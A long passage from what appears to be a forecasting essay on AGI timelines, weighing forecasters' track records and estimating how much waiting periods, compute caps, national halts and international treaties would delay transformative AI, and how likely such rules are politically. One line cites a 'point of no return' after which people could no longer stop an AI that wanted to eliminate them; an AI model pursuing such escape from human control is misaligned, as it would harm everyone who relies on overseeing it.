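| 5 times | 60–80% |

The factor of 5 comes from Todd's forecast for FrontierMath. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 97% in 2030, a little over five years later, and it reached 94% in about 13 months. Hardly anyone would apply that error to every kind of work, since AI has improved most surprisingly in mathematics. A factor between 1 and 2 is easier to defend, because panelists have raised their expectations since 2025 and their forecasts of AI use at work were less far off. Even doubling the panel's implied speed leaves the ten-year chance at about one in three, so adjusting for recent surprises isn't enough to bring LEAP's forecast into line with the AI Futures Project's.

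Economic effects have lagged well behind capabilities. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by late 2026. LEAP's median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, though AI that could do nearly all cognitive work could assist with far more. The small effect so far is weak evidence against TED-AI, which only has to exist inside one company, but it matters for transformative AGI, which requires use at scale.

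### A rule for weighting forecasts

A forecaster can turn a track record into a weight with a simple formula:

weight ∝ starting weight × (probability the source gave to past results)ᵏ

The exponent k expresses how far accuracy on past questions carries over to AGI. The record has no effect at k = 0 and full effect at k = 1. In the 2022 tournament, for example, AI experts gave the actual outcomes of past questions a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. They put the chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 at 46% and 20.5%, respectively. Starting from equal weights, the formula gives these results.

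| k | Weight on AI experts | Weight on superforecasters | Combined chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 39% | 36% |
| 1 | 72% | 28% | 39% |

Only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom, so the figures are only an illustration. They show that a large difference in accuracy can make a small difference to the combined forecast. Reweighting cannot move the combined forecast outside the range of the original answers, and here both groups had predicted slower progress than occurred. A forecaster who expects that error to continue would also need to move each group's dates earlier, as in the table for LEAP.

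For forecasts of the technology, a value of k around 0.5 is a reasonable start, since near-term accuracy is relevant but unproven as a guide to AGI. This gives more weight to people who have predicted AI benchmarks well than to general surveys of AI researchers, whose dates vary by decades depending on how the question is worded. Company leaders' statements deserve a small weight, and only after correcting for their habit of setting early deadlines. Forecasters who use the same model, work in the same office or rely on the same METR report should count as roughly one source. Otherwise a small group that publishes often will dominate the result.

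Superforecasters should get more weight on regulation and war, because their best results are on geopolitical questions with short deadlines. Panels of generalists, such as the one whose estimates Oscar used for deliberate pacing, are therefore more useful for estimating how likely governments are to act than for estimating when AI could automate research. LEAP's dates should be kept separate from no-slowdown forecasts because they already include the chance of such disruptions. Averaging the two and then adding a delay for regulation or war would count part of that delay twice.

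## Estimating how long regulation would delay AGI

How long a rule delays AGI depends on which part of AI development it restricts and what companies can still do. Current proposals range from rules that would delay AGI by a few days to treaties meant to last for decades. The table lists rules from lightest to heaviest. Each estimate assumes that a government has adopted the rule and that companies obey it.

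| Rule | What it restricts | What continues | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Sales of new models | Training, research and use inside the company | Little or none to TED-AI |
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | Use of the newest model in AI research | Training, and research with the previous model | 3.5–5 months to TED-AI |
| Six-week pause in training one model | One training run | All other research | 2–3 days |
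| AI R&D compute cap of 15% | Chips for research | Sales, and research on the remaining chips | About a year |
| National halt | All work on stronger models in one country | Work in other countries | Six months to a year before China catches up |
| Verified international agreement | Training and, in some versions, research worldwide | Use of existing models, and any secret work | Years or decades |

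### Testing before release

A rule requiring companies to test a model before selling it restricts only sales, so it can delay AGI as LEAP defines it but has little effect on when TED-AI arrives.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reaches a similar result with an economic model in which a company divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking chips from capability research delays new capabilities, but taking them from customers does not. A law requiring companies to do more safety research could therefore delay AGI considerably or not at all, depending on where they get the chips for it. The model treats the stock of chips as already committed, so the result is most reliable for interruptions too short for lost sales to affect how many chips companies buy.

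Testing can delay TED-AI if the regulator can also forbid a company to use the model internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving the government that power over models that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the idea but expects disputes over individual decisions, because the science of risk assessment is immature. For the same reason, a forecaster can't quantify this delay. It would depend on how each model performed and how cautious the regulator was.

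### Waiting periods

Under a waiting period, a company may not use a new frontier model to improve later models until a set number of days has passed. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days at first, and Anthropic is trying 14 days as an experiment. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how a regulator could enforce such a rule. The company would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and could use that version only for safety testing until the period ends. It could keep training the model in the meantime.

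Lifland estimated the effect with the AI Futures Model, the simulation in which AI speeds up its own development. He generously assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks.

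| Length of wait | Milestone | Modelled delay | Delay as a multiple of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | SAR | About 2 months | 0.7–1 |
| 60–90 days | TED-AI | 3.5–5 months | About 1.7 |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | 2.1 |
| 14 days | SAR | About 2 weeks | 1 |
| 14 days | TED-AI | About 4 weeks | 2 |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | 2.6 |

Lifland's figures are the medians of wide ranges. The two analyses fit together well, but a flaw in the model would affect both.

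Researchers don't stop work during a wait. As Gould and Bostock explain, they carry on with the best model they may already use, which is only slightly behind the new one. A wait therefore costs only the difference in research speed between the two:

time lost per new model = wait × (1 − speed with the old model ÷ speed with the new model)

Suppose that each new model doubles the speed of research. During a 60-day wait, the company can continue research with the old model at half the speed the new one would allow, so it loses 30 days rather than the full 60. It loses another 30 days with every new model, so after four models the total is 120 days, twice the length of a single wait and close to Gould and Bostock's 126. A company needs fewer new models to reach SAR than to reach superintelligence, so the delay to SAR is shorter.

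If each new model speeds up research by only 10%, a 60-day wait sets research back by less than six days, so waiting periods cause the longest delays when AI is rapidly improving itself. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* counts this as an advantage, because people who doubt that AI will improve itself so quickly should expect the rule to cause little delay. In a ten-year forecast, waiting periods therefore mostly delay AGI in cases where it would have arrived early. Moving TED-AI from July to December 2027 doesn't change the chance that it arrives by the end of 2036.

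The speed of progress without a rule is more uncertain than the effect of the rule. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model so that AI improves only slowly at judging whether a research result will hold up in real use. TED-AI then arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 under the faster improvement that the AI Futures Project assumes. That one disputed setting moves the date by 20 months, four times the longest delay Lifland found for a 60–90 day wait.

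Much longer waits are possible. In August the AI Futures Project suggested that companies should do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If progress were fast, that would leave researchers several models behind the newest, and the loss would be larger. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) also covers a freeze, which forbids using any model above a chosen level of capability for AI research. People could continue the research under a freeze, but the AI helping them would stop improving.

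### A pause in training one model

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks while its other research continues. Lifland reports that, in a forecasting model, this pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

So the company recovers about 94% of the lost time, probably because its researchers keep finding better algorithms during the six weeks and the late training run can use all of them. annawang raises the same problem with rules that stop training during a safety test. Unused improvements pile up as an "algorithmic overhang", and the next training run benefits from them all at once.

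A pause at one company delays the world's first TED-AI only if that company would otherwise have built it. If a rival would have finished a week later, a pause of any length delays the first TED-AI by at most a week.

### Caps on research compute

An AI R&D compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that goes to improving AI. The company may use the rest to serve customers, study safety or screen for misuse. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

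A simple calculation supports that figure. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company without a cap uses 66% of its computing power for capability research. A 15% cap divides this by 4.4. But the cap is a percentage, so the amount available for research keeps growing as the company buys chips. If its stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has since 2022, research compute returns to its old level after

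ln 4.4 ÷ ln 3.3 ≈ 1.2 years

This is also a rough upper limit on the delay. On the day the cap begins, the company has as much research compute as it had 1.2 years earlier, and better algorithms than it had then. If its chips keep multiplying at the old rate, it shouldn't fall more than 1.2 years behind where it would have been without the cap. An estimate of about a year is therefore plausible, but close to the maximum for this cap. Slower hardware growth would raise the limit, to 4.4 years if a power shortage cut growth to 1.4-fold a year. A cap on the absolute amount of research compute would have a more lasting effect, because the company couldn't offset it by buying more chips.

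The AI Futures Project also proposed a stricter split, with at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for improving AI. Companies might disguise capability research as safety research, so they would have to publish the results of the safety work and most of the code, which would give competitors any disguised research for free. The AI Futures Project still assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as using another 5% of the company's computing power to improve AI. By the same arithmetic, the combined 10% gives an upper limit of about 1.6 years.

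Someone has to check how companies use their chips. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job with the chips and hours it used, and classify it as capability research if it helps capabilities at all. The company would publish the share of chip time in each category, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. They argue that the extra safeguards in the full version of the proposal could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat.

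A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has its main effect later, when AI does more of the work. elifland and romeo would combine the two, as does SB 27, a California bill. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think the bill might cause a delay of a year or so, an estimate they call quite optimistic. The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage for the cap or the number of days for the waiting period. It requires independent verification of companies' reports only from October 2028, 18 months after the cap would begin. Startups could also use a large company's models for AI research without waiting or using up the company's cap, and the company might then obtain their results.

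### A national halt

A government could ban its companies from improving frontier models at all. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring them to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training or experiments. Staff could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, and a company that expected the halt could generate training data beforehand. A larger weakness of such a ban is that other countries could continue to improve their models.

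In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States alone halted AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at 4–8 months but expects that China would take about a year to catch up. Chinese companies now make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms discovered in America, and a halt would cut off the supply of new models and algorithms.

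China could match the level at which American companies stopped and still be short of AGI. If the United States restarted when China caught up, the first AGI would be delayed by roughly the length of the halt, minus any time American companies made up afterwards. If the United States never restarted, China would have to get the rest of the way with fewer chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives the United States a nine-to-one advantage in AI computing power, which is a hardware lead of about 1.8 years at 3.3-fold annual growth. A permanent American halt could therefore delay the first AGI by well over a year, though by less if Chinese companies pooled their chips or got round export controls.

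### Agreements that last for years

The AI Futures Project thinks international agreements could delay AGI by years and potentially decades, because no rival would be free to catch up. Its *AI 2040* presents the group's own proposal, Plan A, as a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029. In that scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The AI Futures Project recommends the ten-year delay but doesn't expect governments to adopt Plan A, although it does predict that the effects in the scenario would follow if they did. The delay would last for as long as governments were willing and able to keep the deal. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how long such a deal would survive, and a simulation of AI research is little help in doing so.

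Under Plan A, companies in several countries continue to improve AI slowly and together, so they might build TED-AI well before 2040. A forecaster therefore should not add ten years to the date of AGI.

Plan A makes all AI research public, so that each government can see what the others' companies are doing. Inspectors must also know where the chips are and what they are running. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how inspectors could find the chips. All the factories that make advanced chips are in the United States, China or countries closely dependent on them, so the two governments could order the factories to sell only to licensed customers. Most existing chips are in huge data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and sales records from companies such as Nvidia would lead inspectors to many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that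 inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a stricter treaty. They want to stop progress before anyone builds AGI that can automate AI research, so their treaty would delay AGI itself, potentially for decades. It sets two limits on the number of operations in a training run:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model.
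- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model freely.

The upper limit is below the amount of computation used to train some existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, but developers couldn't train new ones on that scale.

To enforce these limits, inspectors must locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and check whether each large group of chips is running an existing model or training a new one. At first they would probably have to work inside the data centres, but later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do part of the job. Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power outside a monitored site than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does about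 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small group of hidden chips couldn't quickly train a forbidden model.

The treaty also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the rules unenforceable, and relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. The research ban is harder to verify than a training limit, because a few people can develop an idea without a data centre.

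### Countries outside the rule and secret projects

Scher and colleagues estimate that even a pact between the United States and China would delay AGI by only a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere, because the next most advanced developer would eventually reach the frontier. But they argue that the two countries have enough influence to bring in nearly all others, by offering security and access to AI for permitted uses, and by imposing sanctions on any that refuse. Control of chip production makes this more credible, since a country outside the agreement would struggle to replace chips it could no longer buy.

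On regulation by a single country, Mowshowitz (2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) agrees with Amodei that the United States can slow China by other means and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Parrack adds that as AI takes over more research, more chips increasingly mean more researchers, so the American advantage in hardware could let the country speed up again if China came close. Lifland thinks these arguments justify only a short domestic slowdown. He expects that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and therefore requires an international agreement.

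A secret project is harder to rule out, because even if inspectors found 98.5% of chips, the other 1.5% could be substantial. Suppose the leading company had 15% of the world's AI computing power when the deal began. A project that gathered all the missing chips would have a tenth as much as that company. If the company's computing power had been growing 3.3-fold a year, it would have been at that level about two years earlier. Unlike the company at that time, the project couldn't easily buy more chips. But under Plan A its staff could read everyone else's research, so they might need to make few discoveries of their own.

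The missing chips would probably be scattered among many owners, and anyone who gathered them would risk being noticed through their electricity use, purchases or staff. These obstacles should make a secret project slower than an open one, but how much slower is uncertain. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists secret projects among the subjects that need more research.

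### Better algorithms under a fixed limit

A limit on training compute becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Suppose that AGI is two years away at the normal pace and that the leading companies now use 10²⁶ operations for their largest training runs. With hardware growing 3-fold a year and algorithms improving 6-fold, effective compute has to grow 18² = 324-fold to reach AGI. A treaty then cuts the largest permitted run to 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the present size. Algorithms alone now have to supply a 32,400-fold gain:

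ln 32,400 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 5.8 years

The delay is 3.8 years, so AGI arrives in autumn 2032 instead of late 2028. A very strict limit on training might not, by itself, delay AGI beyond the next ten years. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly than assumed here, because researchers couldn't test ideas in large training runs and some methods help only at large scale. If algorithms improved 3-fold a year, reaching AGI would take about 9.5 years, just within the ten-year period.

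The regulator could lower the limit as algorithms improved. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency with that power. To cancel out a 6-fold annual improvement, the agency would have to cut a limit of 10²⁴ operations to 10²² in about 2.6 years. A group of 16 H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, could perform 10²² operations in about a week. The agency would then have to monitor very small groups of chips, which are much easier to hide than data centres.

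That is why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how inspectors could check such a ban. It notes that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, that few people can advance frontier AI, and that AI will probably do more of the research itself. The first two facts limit the places and people inspectors would have to watch. Automation would help inspectors if the AI systems doing the research ran on monitored chips, but it could also let a secret project do without scarce human experts.

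National rules can have the same weakness. SB 27's cap and waiting period cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If algorithms improve 6-fold a year, a new model trained with just under that many operations can match one trained seven months earlier with three times as many. Lifland and colleagues worry that companies could avoid much of the delay by using small, new models for research, and they recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below the threshold.

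### Catching up after a pause

When a pause ends, companies can use all the chips that manufacturers produced during it. Suppose that research effort, counting people, AI systems and the chips they use, would normally triple every year. Companies would do 1 unit of research in 2027, 3 in 2028, 9 in 2029 and 27 in 2030. A pause from 2027 through 2029 would lose 13 units. If companies could resume research in 2030 at the scale they would have reached without the pause, they would make up the loss in about six months.

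This is the best case for catching up, since the AI systems doing the research would be no better than when the pause began, and companies couldn't suddenly triple their skilled staff three times over. The earlier calculation gave a delay of 1.9 years for a three-year halt in algorithmic progress because it assumed no catching up. The real delay from such a pause is probably between six months and 1.9 years if chip production continues, but could be close to the full three years if chip production stops too.

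*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* uses a simple model to explore how unused resources of this kind can speed up later progress. Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of AI automating its own research, calls the extra chips under Plan A "dry tinder" because companies could quickly redirect them to research if the deal collapsed. A compute cap has the same problem on a smaller scale, since the chips that serve customers under the cap could return to research as soon as it ended.

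The AI Futures Project's answer is what it calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side could destroy the other's AI chips if the deal failed. The threat is meant to deter both sides from breaking the deal, and carrying it out would remove the hardware needed for a sudden acceleration. The AI Futures Project also suggests studying a version of Plan A that slows AI mainly by limiting computing power instead of algorithms. This would leave fewer spare chips to redirect, and inspectors could enforce the limits more easily.

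In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to stop AI development and resume it later from a worse position. He prefers rules that let governments adjust the speed as security and public institutions catch up. If a government relaxed a cap from 15% to 20% and then to 30%, research would still speed up, but in smaller steps. The total delay would depend on how long each step lasted, so it couldn't be calculated from the first rule alone.

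## Judging how likely such regulation is

Regulation can delay AGI by a year or more only if governments adopt strong rules before AGI arrives and then keep them. The Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, surveyed a panel of generalist forecasters, who gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing, whether voluntary or compulsory, will delay TED-AI by at least a year. Oscar published the results in December 2026 for Macroscopic Ventures, the funder that commissioned them.

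### The Swift Centre forecast

The forecasters estimated the chance of a delay of at least 1, 6, 12 and 24 months. They made separate estimates for delays from pacing mandated by the US government and from any deliberate pacing. The table combines the figures Oscar reports with limits that follow from them.

| Delay to TED-AI | Any deliberate pacing | Mandated by the US government |
|---|---|---|
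| At least 1 month | Over 50% | 25–30% (four forecasters) or 55–70% (four others) |
| At least 6 months | 19–50% | No more than for any pacing |
| At least 12 months | 19% | 19% or less |
| At least 24 months | Roughly 3–15% | Roughly 15% or less |

The panel's pooled forecast has a median delay of about four months, so a delay of at least one month is more likely than not, and a delay of at least six months is less likely than not. Individual forecasters put the chance that a one-year delay becomes a two-year one at between 17% and 80%, and multiplying those figures by 19% gives the range in the last row. Their estimates varied so widely because they disagreed about how fast China would catch up if the United States slowed down alone, and about whether the two countries could make a deal.

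Some forecasters thought companies' existing precautions might already have caused a month's delay. They thought longer delays would require government action, since persuading every company near the frontier to slow down is much harder than persuading one or two. The four who gave the lower probabilities for a one-month mandate tended to expect TED-AI soonest, which would leave governments little time to act.

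Oscar calculated a shift of seven to nine months in the median TED-AI date, which is close to the panel's mean delay of about eight months. When a forecast covers many years, its median moves by roughly the mean delay, so a small chance of a very long delay can matter as much as a large chance of a short one. The shift may be slightly too large, because the AI Futures Project's dates already include as much pacing as in the recent past, and the panel may have counted some of it again.

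Oscar doubts the calculation's assumption that pacing is equally likely whether TED-AI is near or far. If AI advances quickly, people will be more frightened and may demand action, but Oscar expects this to matter less than the extra time governments will have to pass laws if it advances slowly. Another reason to think so is that President Trump's term ends in January 2029, so later presidents will be in office for nearly eight of the next ten years.

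The panel is skilled at forecasting politics, but it also has to forecast AI progress. If the Swift Centre's generalists underestimate that progress, as Todd found that superforecasters had, they overestimate how much time governments will have, and the 19% estimate is too high.

In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a higher figure for a different event. He sees about a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the "point of no return", after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He thinks that point may come ten years or more after AGI, which he defines as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Many of the pauses he has in mind would therefore come too late to delay AGI. He gives talks only a 15% chance of success if the United States sought a pause now. The 40% is higher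 because a disaster or a new government could change the politics first.

### Pressure for slower development

The people building frontier AI are unusually willing to ask for restraint. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted about 250 fewer names on July 28. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They want the option to slow down, but many might disagree about when to use it.

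Dario Amodei, who also signed, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and holding talks with China. He noted that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Antitrust law is probably one of those reasons, since it restricts agreements between competitors.

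Among Amodei's main rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported his call, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). But Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, has dismissed AI risks as overblown.

But the law Amodei wants might not cause a long delay. In September he hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for each new model, which by Lifland's estimate would delay TED-AI by less than six months. Congress could therefore enact this without causing the year's delay that the panel considered, unless the agency in charge used its discretion to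 lengthen the wait. Some AI law is much more likely to pass than one that delays AGI by a year.

The US government has also shown that it can act without Congress. On June 12, 2026, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because officials feared that users could bypass the safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic restored them on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. These actions didn't stop training, so they probably did little to delay TED-AI. They still matter to a forecast because officials could apply the same discretion to development.

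Such discretion may even make companies want a law. A company that can't predict which models officials will block may prefer a strict rule it can plan around. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the vetting plans left some in the industry wishing for a return to the kind of regulation President Biden favoured.

International talks have produced less. Amodei welcomed a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that after the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. Trump gave no details. A hotline could help the two governments build trust, but neither has publicly agreed to limit training or research.

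Public opinion favours restraint. In AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said too slowly. Still, voters can hold a view for years without choosing candidates by it. Anger about data centres may have a quicker effect, because local officials can refuse building permits. Widespread refusals would slow the growth of computing power even if nobody meant to slow AI, and a forecast that counts only deliberate efforts to slow AI would leave out this delay.

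### Obstacles in Washington and inside the companies

Trump has rejected a slowdown. Garekar quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and calling the companies' concerns a hoax, though ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reports that he also denied downplaying the risk. On September 29 he had six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a voluntary one-page pact. It provides for outside evaluators and oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give it legal force. Even a binding version would mostly require audits, which take little time away from research.

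Without the president's support, a federal law needs two-thirds of each chamber of Congress to override his veto. In the Senate that means 67 of 100 votes, so the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections isn't enough. Garekar found that congressional leaders say something should be done but have no firm plans. The Swift Centre forecasters think state governments are more likely to attempt pacing but less able to cause long delays. California is the most important exception, because several leading AI companies have their headquarters there.

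Fear of China is the objection politicians raise most often. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said the American lead was only six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Someone who accepts this figure might support a three-month delay but would think a two-year one reckless unless China committed to matching it. This may be why the panel's probabilities fall so steeply as the delays get longer.

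Sacks also thinks that companies worried about their own models should slow down voluntarily, and suspects them of seeking rules that would burden newer competitors. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, to a system of official approval. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who trusts the companies far less, also expects strict liability to slow them down. If both are right, a few very large court awards could slow AI development without any legislature voting for it. But a company that expects enormous profits from being first may accept the risk of paying damages.

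Money is a strong reason to doubt voluntary restraint. Karpf points out that Amodei, despite his worries, didn't delay Anthropic's share listing, which went ahead in November. Basu reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while describing a path to a value of over $2 trillion. OpenAI did postpone its listing, and Altman said it would wait until the company could make confident decisions about safety. At the same time, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect growth.

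The voluntary steps so far are small. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, while Amodei wants 60 to 90 for everyone. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that 14-day waits would delay an AI beyond human control by only 84 days, even if that AI is six model generations away and research stops completely during each wait. Investors seem untroubled, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). They may think caution is good for business, or they may not expect this much caution to cost the company any money.

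### Whether rules would stay in force

A president can easily revoke a rule that a president made alone. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) writes that Trump's own June 2026 order created the scaffolding for regulation, but the order left companies free to refuse. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, found that agencies had published nothing when the order's deadlines passed on August 1. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports that the campaign group Protect Democracy is suing to see the framework for reviewing models. While the framework remains unpublished, officials can tighten or abandon it without explaining why.

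The European Union has a statute, the AI Act, but has already postponed its most demanding parts. Forkast reports that only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their enforcement authorities by June 2026, and that the EU then postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, so these duties will start to apply to companies six years and eight months after the proposal. If a law proposed in December 2026 took as long, it would take effect in August 2033.

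European rules also have little effect on when a capability first exists, since they mainly affect releases. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model, although programmers could use it at once. Delays have generally become rarer since.

American courts could weaken a licensing law. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights count as speech protected by the US Constitution. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate models that anyone can download. A limit on training runs in large data centres may be easier to defend in court than a ban on publishing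 weights, because it restricts an industrial activity.

Congress could also override state laws, a step known as preemption. Amodei opposes this for frontier AI, and Mowshowitz quotes him with approval. Amodei wants any federal bill to set a minimum that states may exceed. If Congress instead replaced state rules with a weak national standard, the new federal law could make a long delay less likely.

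### What other technologies suggest

Governments have slowed some technologies for decades, but with others they failed or hardly tried. The table compares several technologies on the two features that seem to matter most.

| Technology | Slowed for decades? | Strong demand? | Would restraint help a dangerous rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Yes, almost everywhere | No | No |
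| Supersonic airliners | Yes | Weak | No |
| Nuclear power | In some countries | Moderate | Not much |
| Genetic engineering | No, apart from a short pause | Yes | Not much |
| The internet | No | Yes | Not much |
| Hydrogen bomb | No | Yes, from the military | Yes |
| Frontier AI | Undecided | Yes | Many officials think so |

Scientists announced the first sheep cloned from an adult cell in 1997 and cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody is known to have produced a cloned baby. Many countries ban human reproductive cloning, and bans are easy to keep when few people want to do what is banned. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban lasted more than fifty years. Supersonic airliners had few customers, and Concorde's heavy fuel use limited its sales at least as much as the ban did.

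Nuclear power is a more useful comparison, since it was valuable and governments had high hopes for it. American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Stricter safety rules then slowed construction further. The country could do without new reactors because utilities could burn coal and gas. France kept building reactors in the 1980s, and China builds them now. A large American slowdown in AI could likewise leave progress elsewhere unaffected.

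In October 1949, soon after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a committee of leading American scientists advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. President Truman went ahead three months later because he feared falling behind the Soviet Union. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed. Genetic engineering had no such rivalry, and its researchers agreed to suspend certain experiments in 1974. They lifted most of the suspension the next year, after agreeing on precautions, and a profitable industry followed.

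Like the hydrogen bomb, AI combines strong demand with fear of a rival, which makes a worldwide slowdown lasting decades look unlikely, but a handful of cases can't show that it is impossible. If a forecaster counts five similar technologies and finds that governments slowed none of them for decades, Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, gives a probability of (0 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2), or about 14%, that they will slow AI for that long. The result depends on which five the forecaster picks. It is also an estimate for a far longer delay than the Swift Centre's one year, and short interruptions like the one in genetic engineering are more common. Unlike most of these technologies, AI has developers who are themselves asking for the means to slow it.

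Countries may also break an agreement after adopting it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. The treaty had no inspectors, so it is a better guide to an unverified agreement on AI than to the inspection schemes Scher and colleagues propose.

### Whether an AI disaster would trigger regulation

A disaster can speed up legislation that would usually take years. A drug bill had been waiting in Congress since 1933. In autumn 1937 a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred Americans, and the following June Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. Countries respond differently to the same event. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany decided within three months to close all its reactors, while China stopped approving new ones for about 19 months and then resumed.

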